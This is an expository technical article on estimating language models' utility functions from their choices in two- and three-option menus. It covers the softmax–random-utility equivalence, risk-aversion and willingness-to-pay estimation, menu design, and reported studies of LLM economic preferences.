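# Estimating a language model's utility function from its choices in two-option and three-option menus

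## Choices, utilities and the logit rule

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. People now use these programs to make decisions as well as to write. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, mention negotiation, lending and advice on household saving, and Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, treat models that shop for their users as a new kind of economic actor. Someone who delegates a decision cannot specify beforehand how to settle every conflict, such as one between a low price and a comfortable room. The model still has to settle the conflicts that the instructions leave open, and a researcher may want to know the rate at which it trades one good for the other.

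Estimating a utility function is a way to find that rate. The researcher asks the model to pick one option from each of many menus of two or three described options, records its picks or how strongly it leans toward each option, and fits a formula that gives every option a number. Economists built the method for people. It works unusually well for language models because the rule by which a language model produces an answer has exactly the same form as a standard model of human choice. This match is algebraic and holds whether or not the language model has anything worth calling a preference.

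### Why infer a utility function, and why look for a price

A utility function assigns a number to each option, and a chooser maximises it by always taking the option with the highest number on the menu. Economists cannot observe a person's utility function directly, so they infer it from choices, a practice called revealed preference. If a shopper could have afforded either of two baskets and took the first, its utility for her is at least as high as the second's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the classic result, Afriat's theorem, that some increasing utility function fits a finite record of purchases at known prices if and only if the record contains no cycle. The record would contain a cycle if, for example, the purchases ranked one basket at least as high as a second, the second at least as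 high as a third, and the third strictly above the first.

The utility function that fits a set of choices is never unique. Doubling or cubing all the utilities leaves every choice the same, so the utilities show only the order of preference. But one quantity useful for measurement stays the same under all such transformations.

Suppose a model books hotel rooms, and its choices follow the formula V = wb − p. Here V is the utility index, p is the price in dollars, b is 1 if the room comes with breakfast and 0 if it does not, and w is the value of breakfast in dollars. A model with w = 5 and a model with w = 40 both prefer lower prices and prefer breakfast to none, but if breakfast adds 20 dollars to the bill, only the second chooses it. Cubing V would not change w, because a room with breakfast and a room without it would still tie when breakfast adds w dollars to the price. If the formula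 is right, w also predicts choices between rooms that have not yet appeared on a menu, which a ranking of ten rooms cannot do.

Economists call w a willingness to pay. Reusens and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which estimated language models' willingness to pay for hotel-room features. Daniel McFadden, the economist who did the most to make such estimates practical, wrote in Access Magazine that the costs and other attributes of the alternatives determine a tipping point at which people switch from one to another. Risk aversion is also a willingness to pay, measured as the return an investor gives up to avoid a unit of risk. Buchanan and Foster used a quadratic utility function to estimate risk aversion in twelve language models. They point out that two models on opposite sides of the tipping point pick different portfolios from the same menu.

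### From scores to answers

Afriat's theorem assumes that a chooser facing the same menu twice makes the same choice both times. *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit* (Breitmoser, 2018) reviews the experimental record and notes that people do not. Language models in ordinary use do not either, mainly for a mechanical reason.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a language model scores tokens. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model computes a vector (a long list of numbers) from the text so far and multiplies it by a stored vector for each token to get that token's raw score, or logit. The stored vectors are fixed after training, but the vector for the text changes with every prompt, so the token "A" can score high after one menu and low after another.

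The softmax rule then turns logits into probabilities. Write u(i) for the logit of token i and τ for the temperature, the number by which the program divides logits before sampling. The probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. Exponentials make all the terms positive and the division makes them add up to one. A decoder, the part of the program that selects the output, draws a token with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the whole process starts again for the next token.

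Over a long answer the possibilities multiply beyond any hope of listing: Hydari and Iqbal work out that 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can make about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences. Hence the appeal of asking for a single letter. If the model must reply "A" or "B" and nothing else, its whole choice sits in one list of logits. Dividing the probability of one label by that of the other removes even most of that list, because the two fractions share a denominator:

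P(A)/P(B) = exp([u(A) − u(B)]/τ).

The difference u(A) − u(B) is the logit gap. At temperature 1, it equals the log odds of label A over label B. The odds depend only on this gap, so logits of 14.3 and 13.2 give the same odds as logits of 1.1 and 0.

Suppose a menu offers a room with breakfast for 110 dollars (A) and the same room without breakfast for 100 (B), and A's logit is 1.1 higher than B's. (All the hotel numbers here are invented.) At temperature 1, the odds of A over B are exp(1.1), or about 3 to 1, so A makes up 75% of the answers that are either A or B. At temperature 2, the gap divided by the temperature is 0.55, so the odds fall to about 1.7 to 1 and A's share falls to 63%. At temperature 0.5, the odds rise to about 9 to 1. The model's logits are the same at all three temperatures.

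*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) traces the idea of a temperature that regulates randomness to Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski in 1985. It gives the usual range as 0 to 2, where 0 means in practice that the model always picks the top-scoring token. Temperature 0 is a poor setting for a researcher who can only count answers, because a score gap of 0.1 in favor of A and a gap of 10 both produce A every time, so the counts don't show how strong the preference is. Very high temperatures are also unsuitable, because they spread probability over the entire vocabulary and the model stops answering with a label.

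### The same rule as a random utility model

Economists had a formula of this shape long before anyone built a language model. They arrived at it by supposing that a chooser's utility has a steady part and a random part, and that on each occasion the chooser takes whichever option happens to come out highest. For language models the corresponding statement is

U(i) = u(i) + τε(i),

where u(i) is the logit, and ε(i) is a fresh random draw for each token from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell-like curve that statisticians use for the largest of many measurements. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below z is exp(−e^(−z)).

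The proof that this yields the softmax rule is short, and Buchanan and Foster give it in full. Token i wins if, for every other token j, the draw ε(j) is below ε(i) + [u(i) − u(j)]/τ. Fix ε(i) at some value z. The draws are independent, so the chance that all the others fall short is a product of terms of the form exp(−e^(−z) · exp([u(j) − u(i)]/τ)). Multiply by the Gumbel density at z, which is e^(−z) exp(−e^(−z)), and add up over all values of z:

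P(i) = ∫ e^(−z) exp(−K e^(−z)) dz, with K = Σ exp([u(j) − u(i)]/τ).

The sum K includes token i itself, whose term of 1 comes from the density. Substituting t = e^(−z) turns the integral into ∫₀^∞ e^(−Kt) dt, which equals 1/K. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of 1/K by exp(u(i)/τ) gives the softmax rule.

So temperature sets the size of the noise. A standard Gumbel draw has a standard deviation of about 1.28. At temperature 1, this is larger than the gap of 1.1 in the hotel menu, which helps explain why B still wins a quarter of the time. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that adding Gumbel noise of a given scale to a language model's logits and taking the top token is the same as sampling at a temperature equal to that scale, provided that the noise is new at every step. Reusing one draw across steps and prompts gives a different procedure.

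In his survey *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) credits the psychologist L. L. Thurstone with proposing random utilities in 1927, for choices between two stimuli and with normally distributed noise. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce started instead from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same when others are added to the menu, and derived choice probabilities proportional to a positive number attached to each option. Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block connected the two approaches. McFadden showed that independent noise, drawn from the same distribution for all options, gives Luce's rule only if that distribution is Gumbel (he called it Weibull). He also made the model possible to estimate from the measured attributes of real alternatives.

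In McFadden's applications the steady part of utility is hidden, and the noise stands for tastes and perceptions the analyst cannot see. He notes that one person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally the same as many people with fixed functions, sampled at random. The researcher has an advantage with a language model, because the noise comes from a random-number generator in the decoder, at a scale the operator sets. With open-weight models (those whose internals anyone can download and run), the researcher can read u directly and do without the noise. Some disturbances are not covered by τε. Hydari and Iqbal list details of how a provider batches and routes requests, which can shift the probabilities slightly before sampling.

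### What the softmax rule leaves open

A language model's outputs fit a random utility model exactly, but this is not evidence that the model has a utility function, because any set of positive probabilities over a list of outcomes can be represented the same way. For example, a model asked for the capital of France will give "Paris" a higher logit than "Lyon". It then answers exactly as a random utility maximiser would if "Paris" had the greater utility. A loaded die also fits, with the logarithm of each face's probability as that face's utility and Gumbel noise added.

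Breitmoser distinguishes two versions of the logit rule for human choice. In unconditional logit, some numbers v reproduce the choice probabilities through the exponential formula, but v need not be related to what the chooser values. He calls v a "choice utility" because it rationalises the choices after the fact. McFadden's version, conditional logit, also requires v to be a constant multiple of the chooser's true utility, plus another constant. An analyst can infer the true utility from choice frequencies only if this relationship holds. Breitmoser also argues that McFadden's derivation assumes this relationship, since one of its axioms amounts to positing that two-option choices already follow the logit formula.

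Part of that worry vanishes for language models, because the exponential formula is in the code. But it holds there for logits, and the researcher wants to know about rooms or portfolios. The step from one to the other is a separate claim:

u(i) = κV(i) + ζ.

V(i) is the utility index of the option that label i stands for, computed from its attributes. The scale κ is a positive number of logits per unit of utility. The term ζ absorbs whatever raises or lowers all the labels together in a given prompt, and it may differ from prompt to prompt without harm, because within a menu it cancels:

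u(A) − u(B) = [κV(A) + ζ] − [κV(B) + ζ] = κ[V(A) − V(B)].

V and κ do not cancel, and the empirical claim is that both stay the same from prompt to prompt. Buchanan and Foster state this assumption for κ when they introduce the link. In their conclusion they make the stronger claim that, within one-token portfolio choices, the softmax rule maps logits to utility without any auxiliary assumption. That is correct if "utility" means the logit, but their risk-aversion estimates describe V, and mapping logits to V does require an auxiliary assumption.

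Unlike the identity, the link can fail, and the hotel example shows how. With V = wb − p, the first menu (breakfast for 10 dollars extra) gives κ(w − 10) = 1.1. One equation cannot determine two unknowns. Let a second menu charge 20 dollars extra and show a gap of 0.1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives κ = 0.1 logits per dollar, and from that w = 21. A third menu is now a test. If breakfast costs 30 dollars extra, the gap ought to be 0.1 × (21 − 30) = −0.9, and the model should take the room with breakfast about 29% of the time. A gap of −0.2 would fit the softmax rule just as well as −0.9 does, but it would contradict the link. (Had the researcher only counted answers, without knowing that the temperature was 2, she would have found κ = 0.05 and still w = 21. Choice counts pin down κ/τ and leave the price unharmed.)

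Every real test compares different prompts, because the logits within a single prompt are just numbers and so always form a consistent ranking. Buchanan and Foster therefore describe the axioms they impose on choices as "not mechanical consequences of the architecture".

Experiments with people give some reason to expect problems with the logit rule. Breitmoser shows that the logit formula with a true utility inside it follows from a few invariances, and that typical experiments violate two of them. The first requires that relabelling or reordering the options make no difference. A model violates it by scoring a room higher just because it is labelled A, and the extra score does not cancel as ζ does, since only one of the two labels receives it. The second, which he calls context independence, requires the noise to stay the same size relative to utility across choice tasks, which in the present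 notation means that κ/τ is constant. Breitmoser cites evidence that people choose consistently across tasks when the range of possible outcomes is the same, which suggests that in people the scale changes with the range.

If the scale κ varies between menus, estimates of both the scale and the price can be wrong. Suppose that breakfast is worth 21 dollars to the model in both menus, but κ is 0.1 in the menu where breakfast costs 1 dollar extra and 0.05 in the menu where it costs 11. The gaps are 2.0 and 0.5. A researcher who assumes a single κ can still solve the two equations, but will conclude that breakfast is worth about 14 dollars.

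## Choosing the utility function to fit

A room with breakfast and a room without it differ only in the breakfast and the price, so a single number w was enough to describe how a model chose between them. Buchanan and Foster offer their models portfolios that differ in expected return and in risk, and their formula for V also contains a single price:

V = μ − βR.

Here μ is the portfolio's expected return for the year, in percent, and R is its raw second moment, the average of the squared return. The menus state a standard deviation σ instead of R, but R can be calculated as σ² + μ². The parameter β is the model's risk aversion, in percentage points of return per unit of R. Risk lowers a portfolio's utility if β is positive, raises it if β is negative, and has no effect if β is zero.

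The formula uses R rather than the more familiar variance because it comes from a quadratic utility function. If an investor gets utility x − βx² from a return of x, her expected utility is E[x] − βE[x²], which is μ − βR. Most other utility functions would require the whole distribution of returns, which a menu that gives only a mean and a standard deviation doesn't supply.

The quadratic function x − βx² is convenient, but it peaks at a return of 1/(2β) and then declines. With β = 0.004 the peak is at 125%, so the decline hardly matters. With β = 0.01 the peak is at 50%, which implies that the investor would rather earn 50% than 60%. Buchanan and Foster treat the function as a benchmark and cite Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, for the view that it approximates the expected utility of many other functions.

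### Reading β as a rate of exchange

Few people have an intuition for units of R, so it helps to ask how much extra return the model needs in exchange for one more point of standard deviation. If return and standard deviation change by small amounts dμ and dσ, V changes by (1 − 2βμ)dμ − 2βσdσ. Setting this to zero gives the slope of the indifference curve, the line through all the portfolios that tie with one another:

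dμ/dσ = 2βσ/(1 − 2βμ).

For a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%, a β of 0.004 gives a slope of 0.24/0.92, or about 0.26. This means that roughly a quarter of a point of extra return offsets one more point of standard deviation, leaving utility unchanged. With β = 0.008, the offsetting return is 0.57 points. The slope also grows with the standard deviation, so with β = 0.004 and a standard deviation of 10%, the offsetting return is only 0.09 points.

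Finance textbooks usually write the trade-off as m − (γ/2)s², where m and s are the mean and standard deviation as decimals (0.10 for 10%) and γ is the coefficient of risk aversion. To convert, put μ = 100m and σ = 100s into V and ignore the μ² inside R:

V ≈ 100m − 10,000βs² = 100(m − 100βs²).

So γ/2 is about 100β, and γ is about 200β. A β of 0.004 corresponds to a γ of 0.8, and a β of 0.01 to a γ of 2. The approximation is good when the standard deviation is much larger than the return, but poor for a portfolio with an 18% return and a standard deviation of 10%, where μ² is 324 and σ² is 100.

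Suppose a menu offers portfolio A, which returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B, which returns 12% with a standard deviation of 40%. R is 225 + 36 = 261 for A and 1,600 + 144 = 1,744 for B. B has 6 more points of return and 1,483 more units of R, so the portfolios tie when β = 6/1,483, or about 0.0040. A model prefers A if its β is above this value and B if it is below. At β = 0.005, V is 4.7 for A and 3.3 for B, while at β = 0.003 it is 5.2 for A and 6.8 for B.

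The scale κ determines how often the model picks the portfolio with higher utility. With β = 0.005, A's utility is 1.4 points higher. At temperature 1, the model picks A 67% of the time if κ is 0.5 (a logit gap of 0.7) and 94% of the time if κ is 2 (a logit gap of 2.8).

### Why one menu cannot identify β

One gap was not enough to find both the scale and the price of breakfast, and the same is true of κ and β. Suppose the researcher observes a gap of 0.7 in favor of A on the 6%/12% menu. The formula requires that

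κ(1,483β − 6) = 0.7.

This equation holds for a κ of 0.5 with a β of 0.0050, a κ of 0.1 with a β of 0.0088, and a κ of 1 with a β of 0.0045. Any β above the threshold of 0.0040 satisfies it with a suitable κ, so the model's choices from this menu show only whether its β is above or below that threshold.

Adding a menu with twice the difference in return and twice the difference in R would not help, because all three pairs of parameters would predict a gap of 1.4. The researcher needs a menu with a different threshold, such as a 4% return with a standard deviation of 10% against an 8% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The safer portfolio has an R of 116 and the riskier one 464, so the threshold is 4/348, or about 0.0115. For this menu, the three pairs predict gaps of −1.1, −0.1 and −2.4 for the safer portfolio, so the researcher can tell them apart with a single observation.

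With many menus this becomes a regression. Write Δμ and ΔR for the differences between the two options in return and in R. The formula for the gap is then

u(A) − u(B) = κΔμ − κβΔR.

A regression of the gap on Δμ and ΔR estimates two slopes, θ₁ = κ and θ₂ = −κβ, so risk aversion is β = −θ₂/θ₁. Buchanan and Foster's condition for separating the slopes is that, across the menus, the average of Δμ² times the average of ΔR² exceeds the square of the average of ΔμΔR. This fails only if ΔR is the same multiple of Δμ in every menu, which means every menu has the same threshold. The method also requires κ to be constant, and any advantage of one label over the other to be the same in every menu so that the researcher can estimate or remove it.

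Because β is the ratio −θ₂/θ₁, it does not depend on the overall size of the logits, so researchers can compare it between models. But the estimate becomes unstable when θ₁ is small. Suppose a model barely reacts to return, with θ₁ = 0.02 and θ₂ = −0.0001. Its β is 0.005, but an error of 0.01 in θ₁ would move the estimate to 0.0033 or 0.01, depending on its direction.

### When a more cautious chooser looks less cautious

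Economists often use a different utility function, one with constant relative risk aversion. The utility of an amount x is x^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln x when r = 1, and a higher r means more risk aversion. But Apesteguia and Ballester showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) that the usual way of adding random noise to such functions can make the probability of choosing the safer option fall as r rises. As a result, choices may not identify r, and estimates of r may be biased.

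An invented example shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose the menu offers $40 for sure or an even chance of $100 or $10, and κ is 100. At r = 2, utility is −1/x, which is −0.025 for the sure amount and −0.055 on average for the gamble. Multiplying the difference of 0.03 by κ gives a gap of 3, so the chooser takes the sure $40 with probability 0.95. At r = 5, the difference in utility is only 0.0000124, so the gap is about 0.001 and the probability drops to 0.50.

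Yet the chooser with r = 5 dislikes the gamble more and would give it up for a sure 11.90 dollars, while the chooser with r = 2 would require 18.20. The choices at r = 5 look random because raising r shrinks the utilities of all these amounts toward zero while the noise stays the same size. The same menu also shows the identification problem. Choosers with r = 2 and r of about 0.65 both take the sure 40 dollars about 95% of the time, so a researcher could not tell them apart from that frequency alone.

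A V that is linear in β cannot behave this way. On the 6%/12% menu, each increase of 0.001 in β raises the gap in favor of A by about 1.5κ, whether β starts at 0.001 or at 0.01, so the probability of choosing A keeps rising with β. Buchanan and Foster cite Apesteguia and Ballester's result as their reason for requiring V to be affine in the risk parameter (a constant plus a multiple of the parameter). The probability is guaranteed to rise with β only if κ is held fixed. If two models have different values of κ, the one with the higher β may still choose the safe portfolio less often, so choice frequencies alone don't rank models by risk aversion.

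*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* recommends another remedy, the random parameter model, in which the chooser draws a new value of r for each choice and maximises without error. The probability of the safer choice then always rises with risk aversion. This model fits a language model less naturally, because the decoder adds noise to the logits rather than drawing new preferences.

### Prices for hotel rooms

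With more than two attributes, the simplest extension is a weighted sum. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave every hotel room a price and six other attributes, each with its own weight in V. Dividing an attribute's weight by the size of the weight on price gives the model's willingness to pay for that attribute. They generated all 480 possible rooms, paired them at random into 240 menus, and had each model choose from each menu as an assistant deciding for a user. The table shows some of the results in Hong Kong dollars per night, next to estimates for human guests from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues. The rooms cost between 1,600 and 3,200 dollars.

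| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

With a weighted sum, the researcher can estimate a price for each attribute from one set of menus. But she has to assume that a harbour view is worth the same on the 10th floor as on the 26th, and the same with or without club access. She also assumes that the model reacts to the attribute and not to its description. That second assumption failed for club access, which the prompt described at some length. When Reusens and colleagues deleted the words about breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's willingness to pay for access fell from 1,874 to 864 dollars.

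The study also shows that estimates of willingness to pay, which divide by the weight on price, can become extremely large when that weight is close to zero. When the prompt said that the user was on a business trip and that the company would pay for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to 92,562 dollars a night, about 58 times the largest price difference a menu could contain. That figure is better read as a sign that price barely affected its choices than as a valuation of club access. When the prompt also included three past choices of the more expensive room, the weight on price became positive, and the ratios no longer measured willingness to pay.

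Choices that are too consistent also make the weights hard to estimate. When told that the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. No finite set of weights maximises the likelihood of such choices, because larger weights always fit them slightly better. Reusens and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, so the noise in their formula represents whatever the weighted sum misses about each menu. Their scale therefore measures how well the formula predicts the choices and does not directly measure the size of the logits. They also excluded four smaller models that tended to pick the first option or appeared to prefer higher prices, so the prices in the table come only from models for which the formula worked.

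### Weights on fairness and on time

Some formulas have a kink. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had models play the dictator game, in which one player offers another a share of a pot and keeps all of it if the other refuses. They fitted a function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt devised to capture dislike of unequal outcomes. Let p be the share offered, g the weight on keeping more than half, and e the weight on keeping less than half (their own symbols for the weights are α and β):

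V = (1 − p) − g·max(1 − 2p, 0) − e·max(2p − 1, 0).

Gumbel noise again turns V into choice probabilities, here over offers in steps of a tenth of the pot. Below an even split, each extra dollar offered costs the player one dollar and reduces the penalty by 2g. V is therefore highest at an even split if g is above one half, and at an offer of zero otherwise. Cook and colleagues report their estimates of g as logarithms. Converted back, they lie between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models, and the estimate for Llama 4 Maverick is 0.17. The human benchmark, from a meta-analysis, is about 0.42. Under this formula, the best offer is half the pot for the eight models and zero for Maverick and the benchmark human.

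The kink separates two kinds of inequality, but the function can never make 40% the single best offer (at g = 1/2, every offer up to an even split ties). Phi 4 offered 40% and justified it as a balance of fairness and self-interest, yet under this formula it counts as noise. Using a single g per model also hides a large effect of wording. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% of the pot when the prompt asked it to advise the player and about 44% when a third-person description asked it to be the player. Gemma 3 offered 0% every time, so its weights, like the budget student's, could not be estimated.

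Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, asked models to divide a day of 1,440 minutes among four activities (work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other). Their utility function is the sum of w·ln h over the activities, where h is the time spent on an activity and w is its weight. Utility is highest when an extra minute would add the same amount of utility in any activity. This makes w/h equal across activities, so time is proportional to weight. For example, an activity with a quarter of the total weight gets 360 minutes.

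This form can be fitted to a time budget without any menus, and one answer is enough to find all the relative weights, because they equal the shares of time given to each activity. Any division of the day therefore fits some set of weights, so the formula can be tested only if the weights have to depend in a fixed way on a person's age, sex, education, earnings, race and marital status. Qi and colleagues estimated that dependence by least squares for 4,307 respondents to the American Time Use Survey, and again for the answers of five models that received the respondents' profiles. They compared the coefficients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and negative for vectors that point in broadly opposite ways. Claude 3.7 came closest to the human coefficients for work, with a similarity of 0.78. Qwen 2.5 had negative similarities for work, leisure and sleep,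 and its coefficients differed from the human ones by 0.189 on average, about twice Claude's 0.094.

There are two reasons for caution about those comparisons. Qi and colleagues set every coefficient for "other activities" to zero as a reference point. The share formula, as printed, then assigns those activities no time, although respondents spent 349 minutes a day on them. Also, the printed prompt template gives a person's gender, age, race, education and income but not marital status, one of the attributes with the largest gaps between models and people. If the models weren't told a person's marital status, a gap there is weak evidence of how they weigh it.

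### Rules in place of a utility function

A researcher can also model choices without a single utility function. In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) explains choices between lotteries with twelve simple rules, such as taking the lottery with the better worst outcome, taking the one with the better most likely outcome, or always taking the one on the left. Each rule picks one lottery or neither. The probability of choosing the left lottery is the total weight of the rules that pick it, divided by the total weight of the rules that pick either lottery. The weights vary with features of the menu.

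Seror fitted this model to people's choices from 9,831 menus in a large online experiment, not to language models' choices. The model's mean squared error in predicting how often people chose the left lottery was 0.0117, compared with 0.0222 for a neural-network version of expected utility and 0.0114 for the best competing model, a mixture of theories. About half the weight went to the two rules that always pick the same side, which Seror attributes to inattentive participants.

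The approach is appealing for language models because many of them also favor a position and because it does not require choices to be transitive. However, it assumes that the twelve rules cover all of a chooser's behavior, so it cannot represent behavior that none of them describes. Several of the rules also need the possible outcomes of each lottery, which a menu with only a mean and a standard deviation leaves out. The model's weights can show that a chooser often looks at the worst outcome first, but they contain no counterpart of β from which to calculate how much extra return would make up for a given increase in risk.

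## Building the menus and recording the choices

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster gave portfolio menus to twelve models and fitted V = μ − βR to each model's answers. Seven of the models are open-weight: Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and 14B (B stands for billion parameters). Five are closed, meaning outsiders can only send them text and read the replies: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the main experiment, none of the models reasoned in writing before answering, because the method requires the whole choice to be expressed in a single token.

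The Gemini model, one of the twelve, may not be the model its name suggests. Buchanan and Foster chose models with stable version identifiers, but the identifier they list for Gemini is "gemini-flash-lite-latest", an alias that Google can point at a newer model. Willison (2026) noted on 7 May that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had left preview, so a newer model was available before the experiment. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a user complains about a similar alias and asks Google for a way to find out which version it points to.

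Buchanan and Foster told the model that it had two options for its annual financial portfolio and asked it to reply with A or B only. The prompt gave each option's expected return and standard deviation in one sentence and ended with the words "I choose Option". It didn't mention how much money was at stake or what the investor needed it for. They sent each prompt in a separate session to keep earlier menus from influencing later answers. They also tried randomly selected tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference.

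With open-weight models, the closing words came at the start of the model's own reply, so a label was the natural next token. Closed models received those words at the end of the user's message and then began a fresh reply, so they could more easily open with something other than a label. This small difference is a reason for caution when comparing the two groups.

### From 14,365 pairs to 680 menus

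The portfolios come from a grid. Expected returns run from 2% to 18% in steps of 1 point, and standard deviations from 10% to 55% in steps of 5 points, which makes 17 × 10 = 170 portfolios and 14,365 possible pairs. Buchanan and Foster removed the pairs with no usable difference in return or in R and kept 13,596. This matches a count on the grid, where 765 pairs have the same expected return and another 4 have the same R.

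For the menus that estimate β, they also left out every pair in which one portfolio dominates the other, with a higher expected return and a lower risk. Every positive β predicts the same choice on such a menu, so the choice gives no information about how risk-averse the model is. They used these pairs to test the model's consistency instead. By the same kind of count, about 7,500 pairs remain, and in all of them the portfolio with the higher return also has the higher R.

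Buchanan and Foster selected 680 of these pairs by D-optimal design, a standard method for choosing experiments that make a regression precise. Here it looks for the menus with the largest determinant,

D = mean(Δμ²) × mean(ΔR²) − [mean(ΔμΔR)]².

A regression can separate κ from β only if the determinant is above zero. The determinant is large when the differences in return and in R are both large and not closely correlated. The algorithm adds one menu at a time, always the one that raises the determinant the most.

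Two invented sets of four menus, with portfolios from the grid, show how much menu selection matters. The table lists each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, and the last column gives the β at which the two portfolios have equal utility.

| Set | Safer portfolio | Riskier portfolio | Δμ | ΔR | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matched | 4%, 15% | 8%, 35% | 4 | 1,048 | 0.0038 |
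| Matched | 3%, 10% | 9%, 40% | 6 | 1,572 | 0.0038 |
| Matched | 2%, 10% | 10%, 45% | 8 | 2,021 | 0.0040 |
| Matched | 5%, 10% | 15%, 50% | 10 | 2,600 | 0.0038 |
| Spread | 2%, 10% | 18%, 15% | 16 | 445 | 0.0360 |
| Spread | 3%, 20% | 17%, 25% | 14 | 505 | 0.0277 |
| Spread | 4%, 15% | 6%, 50% | 2 | 2,295 | 0.0009 |
| Spread | 9%, 10% | 10%, 55% | 1 | 2,944 | 0.0003 |

In the matched set, R rises by about 260 for every extra point of return, so the thresholds are nearly the same. In the spread set, two menus offer a lot of return for little risk, and the other two do the reverse. With R in thousands, the determinant is 0.04 for the matched set and 381 for the spread set, although the mean of ΔR² is 3.6 in both. If each logit gap had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of κ would be 0.47 with the matched set and 0.005 with the spread set.

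Leaving out dominance pairs rules out the ideal design Buchanan and Foster describe, which spreads menus evenly over all four combinations of high and low Δμ with high and low ΔR, so that the products ΔμΔR add up to about zero. In two of those combinations, one option has both a higher return and a lower R, so it dominates the other. In the menus that remain, Δμ and ΔR always have the same sign, so the products are all positive and cannot cancel. Swapping the two options doesn't help, because it changes both signs and leaves the product the same. The regression can still separate the two slopes, but less precisely than it could with dominance pairs included.

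### Mirrored menus and labels with several spellings

Because many language models favor a particular label or position, Buchanan and Foster showed every estimation menu twice, the second time as a mirrored menu in which the portfolios trade labels and positions. From the two gaps between A and B, they calculated the position-corrected gap:

Δz = ½[Δu − Δu(mirror)].

In the earlier 6%/12% menu, the safer portfolio is A. If the model's preference for that portfolio is worth 0.7 logits and label A adds 1.2 logits regardless of what it stands for, the gap is 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9 on the original menu and −0.7 + 1.2 = 0.5 on the mirrored one. The model's most likely answer is A both times, although A is the safer portfolio in the original menu and the riskier one in the mirrored menu. Half the difference between the gaps is 0.7, the preference between the portfolios, and half their sum is 1.2, the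 advantage of label A.

Because A always comes first, the correction cannot separate a bias toward the letter from a bias toward the first position, but it removes both if their combined advantage is the same in both presentations. If label A gained 1.2 logits on the original menu but only 0.8 on the mirrored one, the corrected gap would be 0.9 instead of 0.7.

A model's vocabulary usually contains several tokens that a reader would take for the answer A, such as "A" with and without a space before it. Buchanan and Foster added up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell each label, ignoring surrounding spaces and capitalization. Each label had between five and eight such tokens, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the logit of the whole group is the logarithm of Σ exp(u), where u is the logit of each token, so two spellings with logits of 3.0 and 2.0 count as one label with a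 logit of 3.31.

Ignoring capitals makes the English word "a" count as a choice of label A. If a model sometimes continues the sentence with that word instead of answering, label A's score is slightly inflated. Mirroring cancels this too, as long as the inflation is the same in both menus.

### Logits from open models, counts from closed ones

Open-weight models take little compute to measure because one run of the model on each prompt (a forward pass) gives the logits of the labels. The 680 menus and their 680 mirrors therefore take 1,360 forward passes per model. The final estimates use only the menu pairs that passed the filters for valid answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 200 pairs passed.

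For closed models, Buchanan and Foster counted repeated answers. They drew 20 answers to each of 400 menus and their 400 mirrors, which makes 16,000 answers per model. The other menus test the axioms, and their numbers are in the table. For closed models, they capped each of these types at 400 menus, or 400 groups of menus, to save money.

| Type of menu | Prompts per open-weight model | Answers per prompt, GPT and Claude | Queries per prompt, Gemini |
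|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimation, with mirrors | 1,360 | 20 | 20 |
| Same portfolio under both labels | 170 | 20 | 1 |
| One portfolio dominates | 680 | 20 | 1 |
| Three portfolios, compared in pairs | 1,080 | 25 | 1 |
| Steps on a path between two portfolios | 660 | 25 | 1 |
| With and without a dominated third portfolio | 930 | 50 | 1 |

The axiom tests on Gemini need only one query per prompt because Google's interface returns token log-probabilities, which give the logit gap directly at temperature 1. Buchanan and Foster still sampled 20 answers per prompt from Gemini for the estimation menus.

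They write that the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces expose no log-probabilities. The documentation supports this for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude through software made for OpenAI's models, states that the company ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that part of the reply empty. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, lists a setting that returns log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial now in the company's archive, has worked examples with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two OpenAI models in the study.

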